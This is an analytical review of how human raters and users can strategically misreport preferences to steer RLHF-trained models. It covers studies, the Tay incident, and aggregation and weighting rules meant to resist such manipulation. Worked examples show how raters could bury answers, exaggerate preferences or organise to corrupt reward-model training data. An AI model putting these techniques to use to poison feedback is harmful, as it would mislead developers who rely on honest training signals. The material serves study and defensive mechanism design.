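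The raters weren't always careless. Of the 44 repeated PRISM ratings that differed widely, Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 14 to views the rater had formed on the spot. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The rater could reasonably have seen the answer as balanced one time and evasive the next. People who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. Age, politics and personality predicted inconsistency only weakly, so a developer can't remove it by choosing different kinds of people.

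Removing inconsistent raters reversed many majority verdicts in PluriHarms, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model. Filtering could also make strategic misreporting more effective, because a rater who scored every prompt 100 to get a very cautious model would gain influence when the developer removed less consistent raters.

Raters may also fail to notice when someone reverses their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none. One praised a swapped-in answer as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

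Some participants may have noticed and kept quiet, since 40% showed some sign of awareness during the study or afterwards. Forgetting which of two unfamiliar texts they chose also doesn't prove that the choice meant nothing to them. Still, people with a plan for the model would probably remember which answer served that plan, so most of these participants probably had no plan. This is unsurprising, because the study gave them no stake in the model. Employees of a rival company or members of a campaign group might behave very differently.

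### Users who give feedback for free

Chatbot users have more reason than contractors to try to influence a model, because they will go on using it. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. Developers can't easily check this feedback, since they don't control what users ask and can't make them judge the same answers twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models and estimating how attentive each user is from how often they choose the better model's answer. In their model, the chance that a user prefers model A's answer is

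1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

where p is the share of people who would prefer that answer and η is the user's attentiveness. An η of 0 means that the user picks at random, and an η of 1 means that their choices follow the preferences of the whole population. The developer then trains only on feedback from users with a high estimated η. Cai and Li report that this improved the trained model.

The method is meant to detect careless users, and it would miss many strategic ones. Suppose people in general prefer model A's answers 70% of the time. A user who shares their tastes but reverses every choice on one political topic that makes up a tenth of the user's chats will choose A about 66% of the time. This user's estimated attentiveness is 0.8, so they would probably pass. A sincere user with unusual tastes who chooses A half the time gets an estimate of 0, and the developer discards their feedback as random.

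Users have steered systems that learn from them. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Ordinary users also do this on a small scale. Treiman told GovTech that she intentionally swipes past some videos so that social media algorithms will show her fewer like them. Her swipes are honest feedback unless she might have enjoyed the videos, in which case they are strategic misreports.

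People can also influence training by withholding data. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) describe how creators may limit access to their existing works or change which new works they make. None of these examples shows what share of users try to steer a system or how far they move it. They also can't show how many votes on a public leaderboard, which ranks models by users' choices, come from people trying to promote a particular model.

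### Planning without a known rate

None of these studies measures how often paid raters misreport to influence a model, or whether people who take part in several stages misreport in one to gain in another. Neither can be inferred from the ultimatum-game results, because participants there could see far more easily than most raters which choice would have the effect they wanted. Paid raters may still misreport, and those with a political or job-related stake in the outcome may have a much stronger motive than participants who gave up a few cents.

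A designer can still estimate how many false reports a process could withstand. Wu randomly reversed some of the comparisons used to train two reward models, then measured the average gap in score between preferred and rejected answers. Reversing about 16% of the comparisons halved the gap for the smaller model, and reversing about 33% halved it for the larger one. With 10% reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice the reversals.

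If InstructGPT's 40 contractors had each done the same amount of work, one who reversed every comparison would have corrupted 2.5% of the data. Seven would have had to do this to pass the 16% mark. But if only five raters handled medical questions, one of them could corrupt 20% of the comparisons on that subject.

These figures probably make the process look safer than it is. Wu reversed comparisons at random, so many of the errors favoured different results, while a strategic rater's errors would all favour the same one. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing the 30% with the clearest winners left it largely intact. A false answer is also easiest to defend as a matter of taste when the comparison is close. The designer should therefore count how many people judge the close cases on each sensitive topic, because a large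 workforce offers little protection if only three or four people judge those cases.

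## Choosing a rule that turns ratings into a model

A false comparison in RLHF benefits a rater only if its effect persists through both reward model fitting and policy training. With the same fitted rewards, lying can help the rater if the policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, and be pointless if the policy varies its answers.

### Adding up the raters' rewards

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport to steer the final policy. It describes each answer by a list of numbers called features, which might measure brevity or caution. A rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, and each rater has their own weights.

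Their simplest example has two answers, a = (1/2, 1/2) and b = (3/4, 0). Rater 1 cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and rater 2 cares only about the second, with weights (0, 1). The training method chooses the answer with the highest total reward across raters. If both raters are sincere, a totals 1 and b totals 3/4, so the policy gives a, and each rater gets a reward of 1/2.

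Now suppose rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature and answers every comparison as someone with weights (1, −1) would. The total for a falls to 1/2, while b stays at 3/4, so the policy gives b. Rater 1's payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and rater 2's falls from 1/2 to 0.

This lie is hard to see in a direct comparison of a and b. Under the Bradley–Terry model, rater 1 would sincerely choose b about 56% of the time, and the lie raises this to 68%. The lie is easier to see when two answers differ only in the second feature, because rater 1 has no preference between them but keeps choosing the one with less of that feature. Rater 1 could also make b win by exaggerating and reporting weights of (3, 0). If rater 2 also lies and reports (−1, 1), the two reports cancel out, and the developer learns nothing about which answer is better.

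A method that protects the worst-off rater has the same weakness. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF, which chooses the policy whose lowest payoff to any rater is highest. Suppose rater 2 now has weights (1/2, 1/2). Answer a gives both raters 1/2, while b gives 3/4 to rater 1 and 3/8 to rater 2, so the method chooses a. If rater 1 again reports (1, −1), a appears to give them nothing, which makes them look like the worst-off rater. The method then switches to b, and rater 1's true payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

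### What one rater can do, and what prevention costs

A single strategic rater can destroy almost all the value of a policy trained on summed rewards. The following example puts numbers to the proof. Ten raters each give the first feature a weight of 0.1 and care about nothing else. An eleventh gives the second feature a weight of 1. Nobody cares about the third feature. Answer a has a level of almost 1 on the first feature. Answer b has a level of 0.01 on the second feature, and its level on the third is very slightly higher than a's level on the first.

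When every rater reports sincerely, a's total is almost 1 and b's is 0.01. If the eleventh rater claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1, b narrowly wins. The raters' total payoff drops from almost 1 to 0.01, and the eleventh rater gains just 0.01.

The example depends on letting one person report a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. Scaling all reports to the same overall strength would reduce the damage but not remove the incentive to lie. In the two-rater example, (1, −1) becomes about (0.71, −0.71) after scaling, and b still wins, by 0.53 to 0.50.

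Preventing misreporting can also make the resulting policy worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, any strategyproof method does k times worse than the best policy in the worst case. Their proof gives every answer its own feature, so that raters can rank the answers in any order. Each rater values their favourite at 1, their second choice at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule must either be a dictatorship or choose between two fixed answers.

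Suppose there are ten raters and the rule always picks the same rater's favourite model. That model may be everyone else's last choice, while the same rater's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The rule then picks a model with a total utility of about 1, when the second choice would have given almost 10. A rule that can only pick one of two models fails when all ten raters dislike both.

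Using chance does not avoid the problem. If every rater has a different favourite but they all share a second choice, a random dictatorship never picks the shared choice, and the total is again about 1 instead of almost 10. But if payoffs are never negative, random dictatorship always achieves at least 1/k of the best possible total, because each of the k raters has a one-in-k chance of getting their favourite answer and no policy can give them anything they like more. No strategyproof method can guarantee a larger share.

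These are worst-case results for methods that must work for every possible set of preferences. A designer who can rule out some preferences or policies may be able to do better.

### Taking a median instead of a sum

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that restricts the policies. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's recorded choices most likely. It works as follows:

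1. Fit separate weights to each rater's comparisons. The developer therefore has to keep a record of who made which comparison.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that very probably contains the weights the rater was using. More comparisons make the region smaller.
3. Take one set of weights from each region and find the median for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible selection gives a set of candidate medians.
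4. Score each policy by the average reward it would earn under the least favourable candidate median.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The median limits what exaggeration can achieve. Suppose three raters give a feature weights of −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Both the average and the median are 0.2. If the third rater reports 5 instead of 0.5, the average rises to 1.7, but the median stays at 0.2.

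Using the median alone doesn't stop raters from gaining by misreporting. Suppose three raters have weights (1, 0.4), (0.6, 1) and (0.2, 0). The medians are 0.6 and 0.4, so answer a from the earlier example scores 0.50, b scores 0.45, and the policy gives a. But the first rater values b at 0.75 and a at 0.70. If they report a weight of 0 for the second feature, its median drops to 0, and b wins by 0.45 to 0.30.

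The method's guarantees assume that the available policies form a *hyperrectangle*, a box with any number of dimensions, which excludes cases like this. In a box, training can raise or lower the average level of one feature without changing any other. The best policy then has as much as possible of each feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of each feature with a negative one, so only the sign matters. A rater who likes a feature already counts toward a positive median, so exaggerating adds nothing. Answers a and b don't form a box, because getting more of the second feature means giving up some of the first. Real answers often involve such trade-offs. For example, a fuller warning makes an answer longer.

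If the assumption holds, the most a rater can gain by misreporting is, with high probability,

c · κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, k the number of raters, n the number of comparisons from each rater, and δ the chance that the bound fails. The coverage figure κ is large when a rater's comparisons give little information about some policy that training could produce. The comparisons have to cover bad policies as well as good ones, because a false report might lead to any of them. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each rater halves the possible gain.

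The constant c can be large because it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the strongest possible preference and is about 150 when rewards can reach 5. When people feel strongly, nearly every comparison comes out the same way, so it is hard to tell from the results how strongly they feel. A language model's last layer often has thousands of features, so each rater might have to make an enormous number of comparisons before the bound ruled out a worthwhile lie.

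A second bound limits how far the policy's average payoff falls below the best possible:

c₁ · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + c₂ · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Adding raters shrinks the first part, which reflects the difference between a median and an average. But it raises the second part, which reflects estimation error. To double the number of raters without increasing the second part, the developer needs about four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

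The first part also depends on how people's preferences are distributed. The proof assumes that the median and average of many raters' weights approach the same value, which is true if preferences are symmetric but not in general. If 70% of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 30% give it +10, the average is 2.3 and the median is −1, no matter how many raters there are. The method would then minimise a feature whose average weight is positive.

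Raters still have some reason to misreport even in a box, because estimation error can flip the sign of a median. A rater may exaggerate to make the right sign more likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the second bound still holds when raters do this, so under their assumptions the exaggeration does not harm the policy. It does corrupt the stored comparisons, and a developer who later reused them to measure how much people care about each feature would get inflated estimates.

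### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Developers commonly pool all the comparisons and fit one reward model, ignoring which rater made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the resulting scores rank answers by their *Borda count*, which here means the average chance that a rater prefers an answer to another drawn at random.

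Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as their Borda counts. When the fit is as good as possible, a small change to one answer's score can't improve it, so the answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, must equal its actual win rate, which is its Borda count. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the two orders must match.

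Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a Borda count can give people a reason to misreport. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, A, C. Each rater compares every pair and chooses the answer they rank higher, and the policy then gives the top-scoring answer. The table shows what happens if B's supporters falsely choose C over A, and then if A's supporters respond by choosing C over B.

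| Reports | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sincere | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.00 | A |
| B's supporters put C above A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | B |
| A's supporters also put C above B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | A |

B's supporters lie about A against C because A's score depends on that comparison as well as on A against B, the one that matters to them, which they report truthfully. Voting theorists call this *burying*. Only 21 of the 40 need to do this for B to win. In the last row, A wins again, but the reward model scores C above B, although all 100 raters prefer B to C.

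Burying is fairly easy to detect in this example because every sincere rater prefers A to C. A developer that included this pair in its quality checks would see many raters getting it wrong. Burying is harder to detect when the answer used to bury the target is nearly as good as the target.

The mix of answers shown to raters also matters. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-duplicates, which affect Borda counts. If the comparisons include two near-identical versions of C, and the liars place both above A, only 11 liars are needed instead of 21, because each can mark A down in an extra comparison.

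A developer can defeat this particular lie by reducing each comparison to its majority verdict before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues explain that some developers do this. In the idealised setting, it produces the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Even if all 40 of B's supporters lie, A still beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so A stays on top. The Copeland rule isn't strategyproof in general either, but designers should know that this seemingly routine cleaning step changes the voting rule.

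The link to the Borda count is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. A real reward model scores all answers with one shared set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which a restricted model of this kind ranks an answer below one that every rater considers worse. The Borda count therefore suggests which lies are likely to benefit a rater, but it can't predict exactly how a given reward model will respond.

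### When pooled ratings give no reason to lie

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that pooled RLHF is strategyproof under certain conditions, which seems to contradict all this. In this setting, the trained model faces the same kinds of questions as the raters did, each a choice between two answers. It samples an answer using the Bradley–Terry probabilities rather than always giving the higher-scoring one.

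Everyone's expected payoff is then the same as under a simpler procedure that picks one of each question's raters at random and gives the answer that rater chose. This holds because fitting the model makes its choices match the raters' choices on average along every feature, and people's payoffs depend only on those averages.

If raters always choose the answer they like better, each comparison is a vote on one question. A false vote makes the answer the rater likes less more likely on that question and doesn't help the rater on any other. The procedure is an example of *voting query by query*, which is strategyproof under any rule where an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. If every rater has the same weight on every question, the procedure is also a random dictatorship.

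In the example with a and b, rater 1 votes for b and rater 2 votes for a, so the model gives each answer half the time. The table compares this with the method that adds up rewards.

| Method and reports | Model's answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards, both sincere | a | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5000 |
| Summed rewards, rater 1 lies | b | 0.750 | 0.000 | 0.3750 |
| Sampling, both sincere | a or b, equally often | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.4375 |
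| Sampling, rater 1 lies | a | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5000 |
| Sampling, rater 2 lies | b | 0.750 | 0.000 | 0.3750 |

Neither rater can gain by lying when the model samples from the mixture. The average payoff is lower than the 0.5 from summing rewards when both raters are sincere, but higher than the 0.375 from summing rewards when rater 1 lies. If rater 1 would lie whenever they would gain by lying, the mixture is the better choice.

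A strategyproof method must give each rater who reports sincerely their favourite of the results they could get, given everyone else's reports. Under sampling, when rater 2 votes for a, rater 1 can get either "always a" or "a or b, equally often", and a sincere vote gets the one they prefer. Summed rewards fail this condition because rater 1 could get either a or b and prefers b, but a sincere report gets them a.

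### Why the two results agree

The two papers make different assumptions about how raters choose. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, choices are noisy, and how often raters pick an answer shows how strongly they prefer it, so they can exaggerate that strength. If raters always choose the answer they like better, their choices don't show how strongly they prefer it, so they can't exaggerate.

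*Algorithmic Impact* also shows that sampling is not enough to make pooled RLHF strategyproof when choices are noisy. In the example, when both raters are sincere, rater 1 chooses b 56% of the time and rater 2 chooses it 38% of the time. The model then gives b about 47% of the time, and rater 1's payoff is 0.617. If rater 1 always chooses b, the model gives b 69% of the time, and rater 1's payoff rises to 0.672.

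It isn't obvious that this should count as a lie, because Rater 1 really does prefer b, so each choice is sincere in the ordinary sense. If the 56% rate came from inattention, always choosing b corrects mistakes. Kleine Buening and colleagues recognise this difficulty and define misreporting as a change to the underlying choice probabilities, to distinguish it from noise correction. A developer who only wants to know which answer people prefer can welcome the change, but it is a problem for one who wants to measure how strongly they prefer it.

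The next table combines the two papers' results with the Borda example, assuming that the other conditions for the sampling result hold.

| | Model samples its answers | Model always gives the top-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raters always choose the answer they like better | Lying doesn't pay | Burying can pay with three or more answers |
| Raters' choices also reflect how strongly they feel | Exaggerating pays | Exaggerating pays, and burying can too |

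The incentive to misreport in the lower-left cell may be very small, because the difference between pooled RLHF and a random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive. But the bound on this difference depends on the question where each rater's preference is weakest, so it guarantees little if raters are nearly indifferent on some questions.

### Conditions that real systems break

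Even if the model samples, raters can gain from burying when the comparisons in training differ from the choices the model faces in use. Suppose the same 100 raters compare all three pairs, but users only ask questions where the model has to choose between A and B. If B's supporters falsely say that C is better than A, they lower A's score, so the model gives B more often. The lie can't hurt them, because the model never has to choose between A and C. Raters therefore risk little by lying on training prompts that seldom come up in use. The sampling result also covers only choices between two answers, whereas a chatbot chooses among countless possible texts.

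Real models may sample far less evenly than the result requires. In the standard formulation that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained policy gives answer y with a probability proportional to

p₀(y) · e^(β·r(y))

where p₀ is the probability before this training, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose two answers were equally likely beforehand, and raters prefer the first by 60% to 40%. If β is 1, the model gives the first answer 60% of the time, as the sampling result requires. If β is 10, it does so about 98% of the time. The model then behaves almost as if it always gave the top-scoring answer, and small false changes in the rewards can have large effects. Users or developers who reduce a model's randomness after training push it the same way.

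Raters' influence must also not depend on what they report. A developer breaks this condition by giving more weight to raters who agree with the majority or with its own labels. A rater with unusual views may then gain by giving the answers the developer expects on some questions, so as to keep their influence on the ones they care about. A fixed limit on the number of comparisons per rater would not create this incentive.

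Human choices are also noisy. In one of the four datasets that *Algorithmic Impact* analyses, people chose between two patients who needed a kidney. When they saw the same pair again, they changed their choice 6.9% of the time. This is fairly close to the noise-free case, but ratings of chatbot answers may be much noisier.

The strategyproofness result also assumes that preferences are weighted sums of features that training doesn't change. It applies exactly if the developer trains only a final layer on top of a fixed model, but RLHF often adjusts the whole model. A developer who wants to rely on sampling should therefore test whether it still removes the benefit of lying in the actual system.

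### What random dictatorship costs

Random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel, which can be very harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but a minority need the information badly.

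Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grant, and 20% gain 10. Always mentioning it gives an average payoff of 1.2. A policy that follows the majority or the median preference never mentions it and gives 0. A random dictatorship mentions it 20% of the time and gives 0.24. This is far below the best result, but the minority still gets some of what it needs.

*Algorithmic Impact* measures payoffs against a model that chooses at random, so they can be negative. It proves that, with less favourable preferences, a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best average payoff. The worst cases arise when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority mildly opposes it. This doesn't conflict with the one-in-k guarantee above, which only applies if payoffs can't be negative.

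Real preferences are usually less extreme. The same paper estimates people's preferences from recorded choices in four datasets and calculates how much a random dictatorship would lose. The datasets cover kidney allocation, answers from language models, food donations, and whom a self-driving car should save, the last from a large online study called Moral Machine. The last column shows how people split on the average question.

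| Dataset | Loss compared with the best policy | Average split between majority and minority |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 83–17 |
| Language-model answers | 26.0% | 80–20 |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 76–24 |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 70–30 |

The losses rise as people disagree more. For language-model answers, a random dictatorship keeps 74% of the best policy's improvement over choosing at random. That dataset had k = 2,387 raters, so a one-in-k result would have kept less than 0.1%. The worst-case theorems are therefore a poor guide to the likely loss here.

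The figures have limits as forecasts. The food dataset has only 19 people, though they made 45 choices each. The analysis reduces each language-model answer to 15 features, which may miss things people care about. It also assumes the recorded choices are sincere, so it can't show how much a strategyproof rule would gain by preventing actual misreporting. To justify a 26% loss on strategic grounds alone, a developer would need reason to think that misreporting would cause a loss at least as large.

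Developers usually can't find the best policy from comparisons, so it is also a demanding standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons don't always reveal which answer has the higher average value, since they may not show how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues report that when each rater makes only one comparison, every method does badly on some set of preferences, even if the raters are sincere. It is therefore fairer to compare a rule with another method the developer could use. A developer that pools ratings from decisive raters and samples the model's answers may already have most of the loss that a random dictatorship would cause.

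A developer can implement a random dictatorship with one model instead of training a separate model for every rater. The model's own randomness replaces the random choice of a rater, and can reproduce the rule's expected payoffs exactly or as closely as desired. When raters were highly decisive, people's payoffs also varied less under this rule than under pooled RLHF or the policy with the highest average payoff. Some people still did worse than they would have under random choices.

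Whether the randomness is acceptable depends on the question. If people disagree about how blunt a reply should be, giving blunt replies to some users and gentler ones to others may be a reasonable compromise. On a question of fact, such as the safe dose of a medicine, a model that followed a randomly chosen rater would sometimes repeat that rater's mistake.

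## Keeping raters honest over repeated rounds

Under the rules in the previous section, developers collect every rating before training starts. But developers often collect ratings in rounds, retraining the model after each round and then asking raters about its new answers. This gives raters opportunities to misreport that they wouldn't have in a single round.

If the developer gives more weight to raters with a good record, someone who cares only about one political topic can rate everything else carefully for months, then use the added influence on that topic.

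Raters can also learn how others report. In the earlier Borda example, B's supporters needed to know that A was ahead and that 21 of them had to bury it. They would have to guess this in a single round, but over several rounds they can watch how the updated model answers and adjust their reports, even if the developer hides the interim results.

Finally, raters' reports in one round affect which comparisons appear in the next. Suppose 30% of a model's answers contain a joke. If the developer pairs answers at random, 42% of the pairs will have one answer with a joke and one without. If a few raters mark down every joke in the first round and the share of answers with jokes falls to 5%, fewer than 10% of the next round's pairs will offer that choice. Raters who like jokes then have far fewer chances to vote for them.

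### Weighting raters by their accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to keep raters honest without paying them. In each round, the current model produces pairs of answers to a set of prompts. For each pair, every rater reports a number from 0 to 1, the chance that the first answer is the better one. The developer takes a weighted average of these numbers, with equal weights in the first round, and trains the model on the result. After releasing the model, the developer learns from customers' experience which answer in each pair was really better, and records this as 1 or 0. Each rater's weight then changes to

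new weight = old weight × (1 − α × squared error)

where the squared error is the squared gap between the rater's report and the recorded outcome, averaged over the round's pairs, and α sets how harshly the rule punishes errors. Every imperfect report costs some weight, but only relative weights matter in the average, so accurate raters gain influence as others lose weight faster.

Suppose α is 0.5 and a rater believes that the first answer has a 70% chance of being better.

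| Report | Weight kept if the first answer is better | Weight kept if the second is better | Expected weight kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.955 | 0.755 | 0.895 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.595 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.850 |

Honesty is best because a rater with belief b who reports r has an expected squared error of (r − b)² + b(1 − b). The second term is the same whatever the rater reports, and the first is zero only when the report equals the belief. If the rule used the absolute gap between report and outcome instead of its square, a rater with a belief of 0.7 would have an expected error of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.

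The rule also helps the developer find good raters. Hao and Duan measure this by *regret*, the developer's total squared error minus that of the rater who turns out to be the most accurate. Suppose one of five raters is always right and certain, while the other four always report 0.5. With equal weights, the average misses the truth by 0.4, so regret grows by 0.16 per round. The accuracy rule shifts weight to the good rater, which shrinks the weighted average's errors. The next table uses the α that Hao and Duan recommend, which depends on the numbers of raters and rounds.

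| Rounds | Regret with equal weights | Regret with accuracy weights | Hao and Duan's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 6.6 | 27 |
| 400 | 64 | 13.5 | 54 |

Quadrupling the number of rounds quadruples the regret under equal weights but only about doubles it under the accuracy rule, because the rule's limit on regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The limit is less useful in a short process. After 100 rounds, which take almost two years at one round a week, it is still higher than the regret from equal weights in this example. Equal weights can also do well when raters' errors cancel out, since the average may then be more accurate than any one rater.

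The median does worse here than in a single vote. The one-shot result assumed that raters cared only about how close the outcome was to what they wanted, whereas Hao and Duan assume that raters want the developer to use their own report. If three raters believe 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, only the middle one has any influence, so the others can gain by also reporting 0.6. Raters could settle on any number this way, because if two report 0.1, for example, the third gets no influence by reporting anything else. A follow-up paper, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), argues against the median for a different reason. Even when everyone is honest, the median can ignore the most accurate rater in every round, so its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

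### What raters want from their weight

The proof that raters report honestly assumes that they want as much weight as possible over the whole process. This is plausible where weight brings money or standing. Hao and Duan point to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who falsely claimed experience or equipment to get better-paid work.

Even then, raters may care about their share of the total weight rather than the amount, since doubling everybody's weight gives nobody more influence. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, showed that the same squared-error rule can reward lying if raters want a larger share. Suppose nine of ten raters report 0, and the tenth thinks the probability of a 1 is 0.5. If the outcome is 1, the other nine lose a lot of weight, so each unit the tenth has kept becomes a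 larger share of the total. The tenth can therefore increase its expected share by reporting more than 0.5, which preserves more of its weight in that case. With α at 0.5, the best report is about 0.62, but it raises the rater's expected share only from 12.57% to 12.66%, a gain few people would bother to lie for.

Freeman and colleagues' corrected rule compares each rater's error with the weighted average error of the group:

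new share = old share × (1 − η × (own error − average error))

where η plays the role of α. A rater's expected share now falls in a straight line as their own expected squared error rises, so honesty is best again. On real forecasts from a contest run by the website FiveThirtyEight, the corrected rule had almost the same regret as a standard rule that is not truthful. But the proof covers only raters who think one round ahead.

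In *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) extended the guarantee to raters who plan for any later round. Their method selects raters by lottery. After each round, it draws one rater for every past round and gives that rater a penalty point with a probability of 1/2 plus a quarter of their error in that round. The rater with the fewest points is selected next. Since a larger error always raises the chance of a penalty, no rater can improve their prospects by lying. However, the method learns more slowly than the simpler rules. Leaving aside constants and a logarithmic factor, its regret grows with √(TN) for T rounds and N raters, compared with √(T ln N) for those rules. With 100 raters, the first quantity is nearly five times the second.

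Komiyama and colleagues assume that raters' beliefs about every round are fixed before the process begins, and that raters believe the rounds are independent of one another. Repeated RLHF breaks both assumptions, because one round's reports help determine the next round's questions. Suppose a rater with a belief of 0.7 could, by reporting 1, move the next round from a topic where they can only guess to one where they are 90% sure. Under Hao and Duan's rule with α at 0.5, an honest rater would expect to keep 0.895 × 0.875, or 0.78, of their weight after two rounds. A rater who misreported would expect to keep 0.85 × 0.955, or 0.81. A single rater will rarely have that much control over the questions, but an organised group might. Choosing the prompts independently of past ratings would reduce this incentive, though past ratings would still affect the answers, which come from the updated model.

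A more basic problem is that a rater who wants a particular model may gladly accept a lower weight to get it. In one of Hao and Duan's 2026 simulations, with five raters, 500 rounds and 20 prompts per round, the recommended α is about 0.053. At that value, the worst possible report on one of the 20 prompts lowers a rater's weight by at most 0.27%. A rater who cares about a single topic could lie about it in every round and remain influential by answering the other 19 prompts well.

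Accumulated weight also takes a long time to disappear. Hao and Duan prove that a more accurate newcomer will overtake an established rater within

ln(weight ratio) / (α × accuracy gap)

rounds, and they describe this as quick. In the same simulation setting, however, if the established rater has ten times the newcomer's weight and a squared error that is higher by 0.1, the limit is 431 of the 500 rounds. The same formula applies to a trusted rater who becomes less accurate on purpose. A designer who worries about this could score each sensitive topic separately, so that a good record on recipes gives a rater no extra influence over election questions.

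### When there is no right answer to check

The 2024 version of the rule depends on customers to reveal which answer was really better. This works if the question has a correct answer that customers eventually discover, but on a matter of taste they can reveal only what they like.

Suppose 60% of customers prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, and each round checks one such pair against one customer's view. A rater who prefers the gentle answer and sincerely reports 0 for the blunt one keeps an expected 70% of their weight per round when α is 0.5. If they instead report 0.6, their estimate of what customers want, they keep 88%. After ten rounds, the sincere rater's expected weight is about a tenth of what it would have been if they had predicted customers' views. The rule suits raters whose job is to provide evidence about a fact or about other people's views. If raters are there to represent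 themselves, it rewards misreporting and reduces the influence of those who report sincerely.

Hao and Duan's 2026 paper avoids this difficulty by changing the task. Its raters report physical facts, such as whether a road is congested or a radio channel is in use, and sensor data or transmission records later show who was right. If this check is wrong 10% of the time, a rater who puts the chance of congestion at 0.7 should report 0.66, the chance that the check will record congestion. More generally, the best report differs from the rater's true belief by no more than the error rate, provided the errors are unrelated to the raters' reports. A check by another AI model trained on the same raters' answers would not meet this condition.

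Without an outside check, developers often estimate the truth from the ratings themselves. One common method alternates between estimating the right answers from the raters and estimating the raters' reliability from those answers. Hao and Duan show that raters can gain by siding with the majority. Suppose the method starts by treating five raters as 80% reliable, and four of them answer "yes". If the fifth answers "no", the method puts the chance that "yes" is right at 98%, even if the fifth is the only one who checked the facts. With a neutral starting assumption about reliability, the fifth rater's reliability score becomes 0.34, compared with 0.67 for answering "yes".

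Incentives can't produce a preference that a rater doesn't have. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish whether responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. If a rater has no view, but their ratings count for more when they match other raters', they will try to guess the popular answer. Their ratings may then become more consistent without becoming more informative.

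Nobody has shown that these weighting rules make human raters more honest. In the 2024 simulations, a computer generated both the raters' preferences for summaries of Reddit posts and the "true" preferences used to score them. The 2026 experiments used real radio measurements to train versions of GPT-2, an early language model, to recognise busy channels. Hao and Duan's rule outperformed the alternatives, but the raters were radio receivers, and their misreports came from the researchers' model of selfish behaviour.

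### Charging for influence

A developer can instead make raters or groups pay for the effect they have on others. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a service that trains one model for several groups, such as departments of a company. Each group reports its size and a reward model that scores possible answers. The service trains the model to maximise the groups' total value, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

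The payment idea is easiest to understand with two groups, two possible models and no such penalty. Each number is the amount of money a model is worth to a group.

| | Blunt model | Gentle model |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 6 |

If both groups are honest, the service trains the blunt model. Without payments, group 2 could claim that the gentle model is worth 8 to it. The gentle model would then win by 9 to 8, and group 2 would gain 3.

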